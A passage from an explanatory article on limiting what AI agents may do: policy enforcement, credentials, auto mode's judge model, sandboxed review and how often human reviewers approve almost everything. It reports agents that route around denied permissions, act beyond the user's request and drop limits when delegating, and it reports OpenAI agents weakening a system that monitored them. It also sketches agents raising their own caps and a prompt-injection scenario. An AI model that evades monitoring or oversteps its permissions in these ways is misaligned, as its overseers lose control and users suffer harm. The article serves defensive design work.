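| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 96% |
| Exact arguments | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | 91% |

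Rules on exact arguments did far better than the other rules, but Sharma and colleagues wrote them from the benchmark's own solutions. A real system has no solutions for future requests, so it has to work out the right arguments from what the user asked. In the rent task, Progent would also have allowed a payment of 0.01, while CaMeL blocked even the correct payment of 1,200.

An agent can also do more than the user wanted while staying within its permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that when someone denies an agent permission, it looks for another way to do the task. That is often useful, but not if the person objected to the result rather than the method. If the refund service rejects an $80 refund on order 1042, the shop's agent might send an $80 replacement instead, unless replacements count towards the same total as refunds.

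### Limits lost in translation

A correct policy can lose some of its limits before it reaches the service that applies it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that grants a general right to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential as valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

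To rule this out, Zhou and Zhang require that

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the credentials and rules that implement it. *E* gives all the effects those controls allow, *α* translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The policy must permit every effect the controls allow. "Summary sent to Bob" is in the set on the left but not in the one on the right, so the mail credential fails the test. Controls that block more than the policy requires would pass, but they would also prevent some useful work.

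A token that contains only "refund" and no order number fails the same test if the shop's policy covers only order 1042. The translation *α* also has to be right. If it treats a dollar amount as cents, the condition can appear to hold while the customer receives a hundred times the permitted amount.

Software can check the condition automatically if the policy and the effects are written in a simple enough logical language, such as Datalog. Zhou and Zhang add that the translation must include every possible effect, and that the agent must have no way around the controls. For a limit on totals or the order of steps, the condition has to cover whole histories of actions.

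Agents can also lose limits when they pass work on in ordinary language. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different people or organisations had to cooperate or negotiate. When agents delegated tasks, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened instructions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. A macaroon would preserve a price ceiling that the message left out, but only if software had already put the ceiling in it.

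### Effects that no check covers

Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were such edits, which the reviewing model never checked. Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, where agents edited the underlying files when the usual command wasn't available. It missed 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked in those tasks.

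Reviewing every edit would close that gap but slow down routine work. Even then, the text of an action may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the same standard command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only the build files, but in the other, a settings file makes it delete the source code and its history too.

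Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and a model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Replacing auto mode's reviewing model with Caper, with everything else kept the same, cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. None of the tools tried to detect the isolated container or delay the damage until later, as a careful attacker's tool might. Caper also can't test a real refund in advance, because restoring a container doesn't bring back money that has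 already been sent.

A tool may also change after the shop has approved it. Suppose the supplier of an address-checking tool starts sending every address to an advertising company. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the shop's rules still permit it. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may read, where it may send the data and what it may change. When a contract changes, software checks whether the existing permission still covers the tool. The check works only if the supplier declares the change. The shop can keep using the old version only if the tool runs on the shop's own computers rather than the supplier's.

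### Who can change the boundary?

An agent that can edit its own policy has no fixed limit, because it can raise the $500 cap to $5,000 and then pay that much. Letting it edit the data the policy relies on can be just as dangerous. If it can edit the order database, it could change the price of the $50 headphones to $500 and refund $500. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for monitoring them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

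The shop should therefore keep the policy, the order records and the logs where the agent can't write to them, and require a separate login to change the rules. By default, auto mode's reviewing model is instructed to block changes to the agent's own permission settings, but it can miss one. If the operating system denies the agent write access to the settings file, the block doesn't depend on a model recognising what the agent is trying to do.

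The right to approve a request shouldn't include the right to change the rules. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a system doesn't record who wrote each rule, it can safely accept rule changes from someone trusted just to answer requests only if those changes don't allow anything the rules now deny.

Somebody still has to be able to raise the cap, and that person can make a mistake. The shop can require a second employee to approve each change. But if the shop uses a coding agent to maintain the refund service, the agent in effect writes the cap, and the only protection is the employee who reviews its code.

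### When people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most requests are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, so they do scrutinise some requests.

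An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

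People without a software background also approve actions that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these. Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An "ask me" rule can therefore work as written and still let unrequested actions through. The two groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited extra participants for the second.

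This changes when the shop should escalate. If an employee catches only a share *k* of wrong refunds, and refuses no good ones, a review is worth its cost only if

(1 − *p*)*a* > *c_r*/*k*.

The left side is the expected loss from paying the refund without a review. A $5 review is worth its cost only if that loss exceeds about $37 when the employee catches 13.6% of mistakes, or $100 when the employee catches 5%. At the 5% rate, a $500 refund is worth reviewing only when the agent's confidence is below 80%. Sending more requests to the same employee may lower *k* further.

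A shop can measure *k* by planting mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that contain serious errors, using software to block those proposals from taking effect, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject a proposal. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy states. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or the shop will measure how well reviewers spot obvious fakes.

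It may also help if requests show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings if it can't, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. The action that runs must also be the one the reviewer approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that an agent may do something different from what the user approved. The refund service can prevent this by comparing the order, amount and recipient with the stored approval just before it pays.

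### When people switch the limits off

Users who find approval requests tiresome can remove them. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

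A stricter rule can give less protection if users switch it off. If a rule stops every harmful action but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions, it stops about 75% of harm, assuming the harm is spread evenly across sessions. A check that stops 89% and stays on would prevent more harm.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the user had seen a permission request that showed a command but not what it would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), every method then in commercial use for reducing permission requests either widened what the agent could do or relied on a correctly configured sandbox.

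### Fixed rules or a model as judge?

Anthropic built auto mode to replace most of these requests with a model's decisions, and made it the default for many customers in August 2026. People disagree about whether a model should make these decisions.

Fixed rules are predictable, and clever wording can't change how they apply, but they miss context. Deleting a folder may be what one user asked for and a disaster for another, and a rule based only on the folder's name has to treat both cases alike. A model can use the request to tell the cases apart, but it can also misjudge them, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

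Auto mode's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a web page can lead it to approve an action. The judge first makes a quick decision that favours blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The table shows how often auto mode has been wrong.

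| Test | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions in their unclear tasks | 81.0% | – |
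| Ji and colleagues: only the 160 actions that reached the judge | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues chose tasks that would be hard to judge, and tested a version from before April 2026, which Anthropic has since improved. Their results are therefore compatible with Anthropic's, and show how much the error rate depends on the task. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%).

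In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A stricter judge would also block more harmless actions. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6% of the 52 bad actions, but it would have blocked 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40.

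Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the result is mainly due to the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of how well the judge works.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files before running its tests, but the program that fetches them is malicious and steals data. He doubts any judge could catch this, because the command looks routine. He would rather keep valuable data and dangerous tools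 out of the agent's reach.

### Combining rules and a judge

Claude Code already uses both fixed rules and a judge. A user's fixed rules apply before the judge considers an action, and auto mode suspends any rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary programs. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to a person. Anthropic has also designed the judge never to approve sending secrets outside the company. That protection is weaker than blocking the network connection, because it depends on the judge recognising that an action would send secrets out.

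Caper combines them differently, by giving the judge recorded facts. Wu and colleagues made a harmless copy of each of their 102 dangerous tasks, with the same request and command. A judge that read only the conversation blocked the command in 61.8% of the copies. With a record of what the command had done, the judge blocked it in 1.0%.

The shop could keep its fixed rules and have a judge read each conversation for signs of fraud, allowing the judge only to make decisions stricter. But then the judge couldn't help a customer whom the rules treat too strictly, so adding it wouldn't reduce the pressure to loosen the rules.

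To reduce that pressure, the shop has to let the judge approve something that now needs a person. It could keep its ownership and price rules and the $500 cap, and let the judge decide refunds between $100 and $500 that currently go to an employee. Customers would get their money sooner. An attacker could gain up to $500 from one automatic refund, up from $100, but the $2,000 daily total would still limit the shop's loss.
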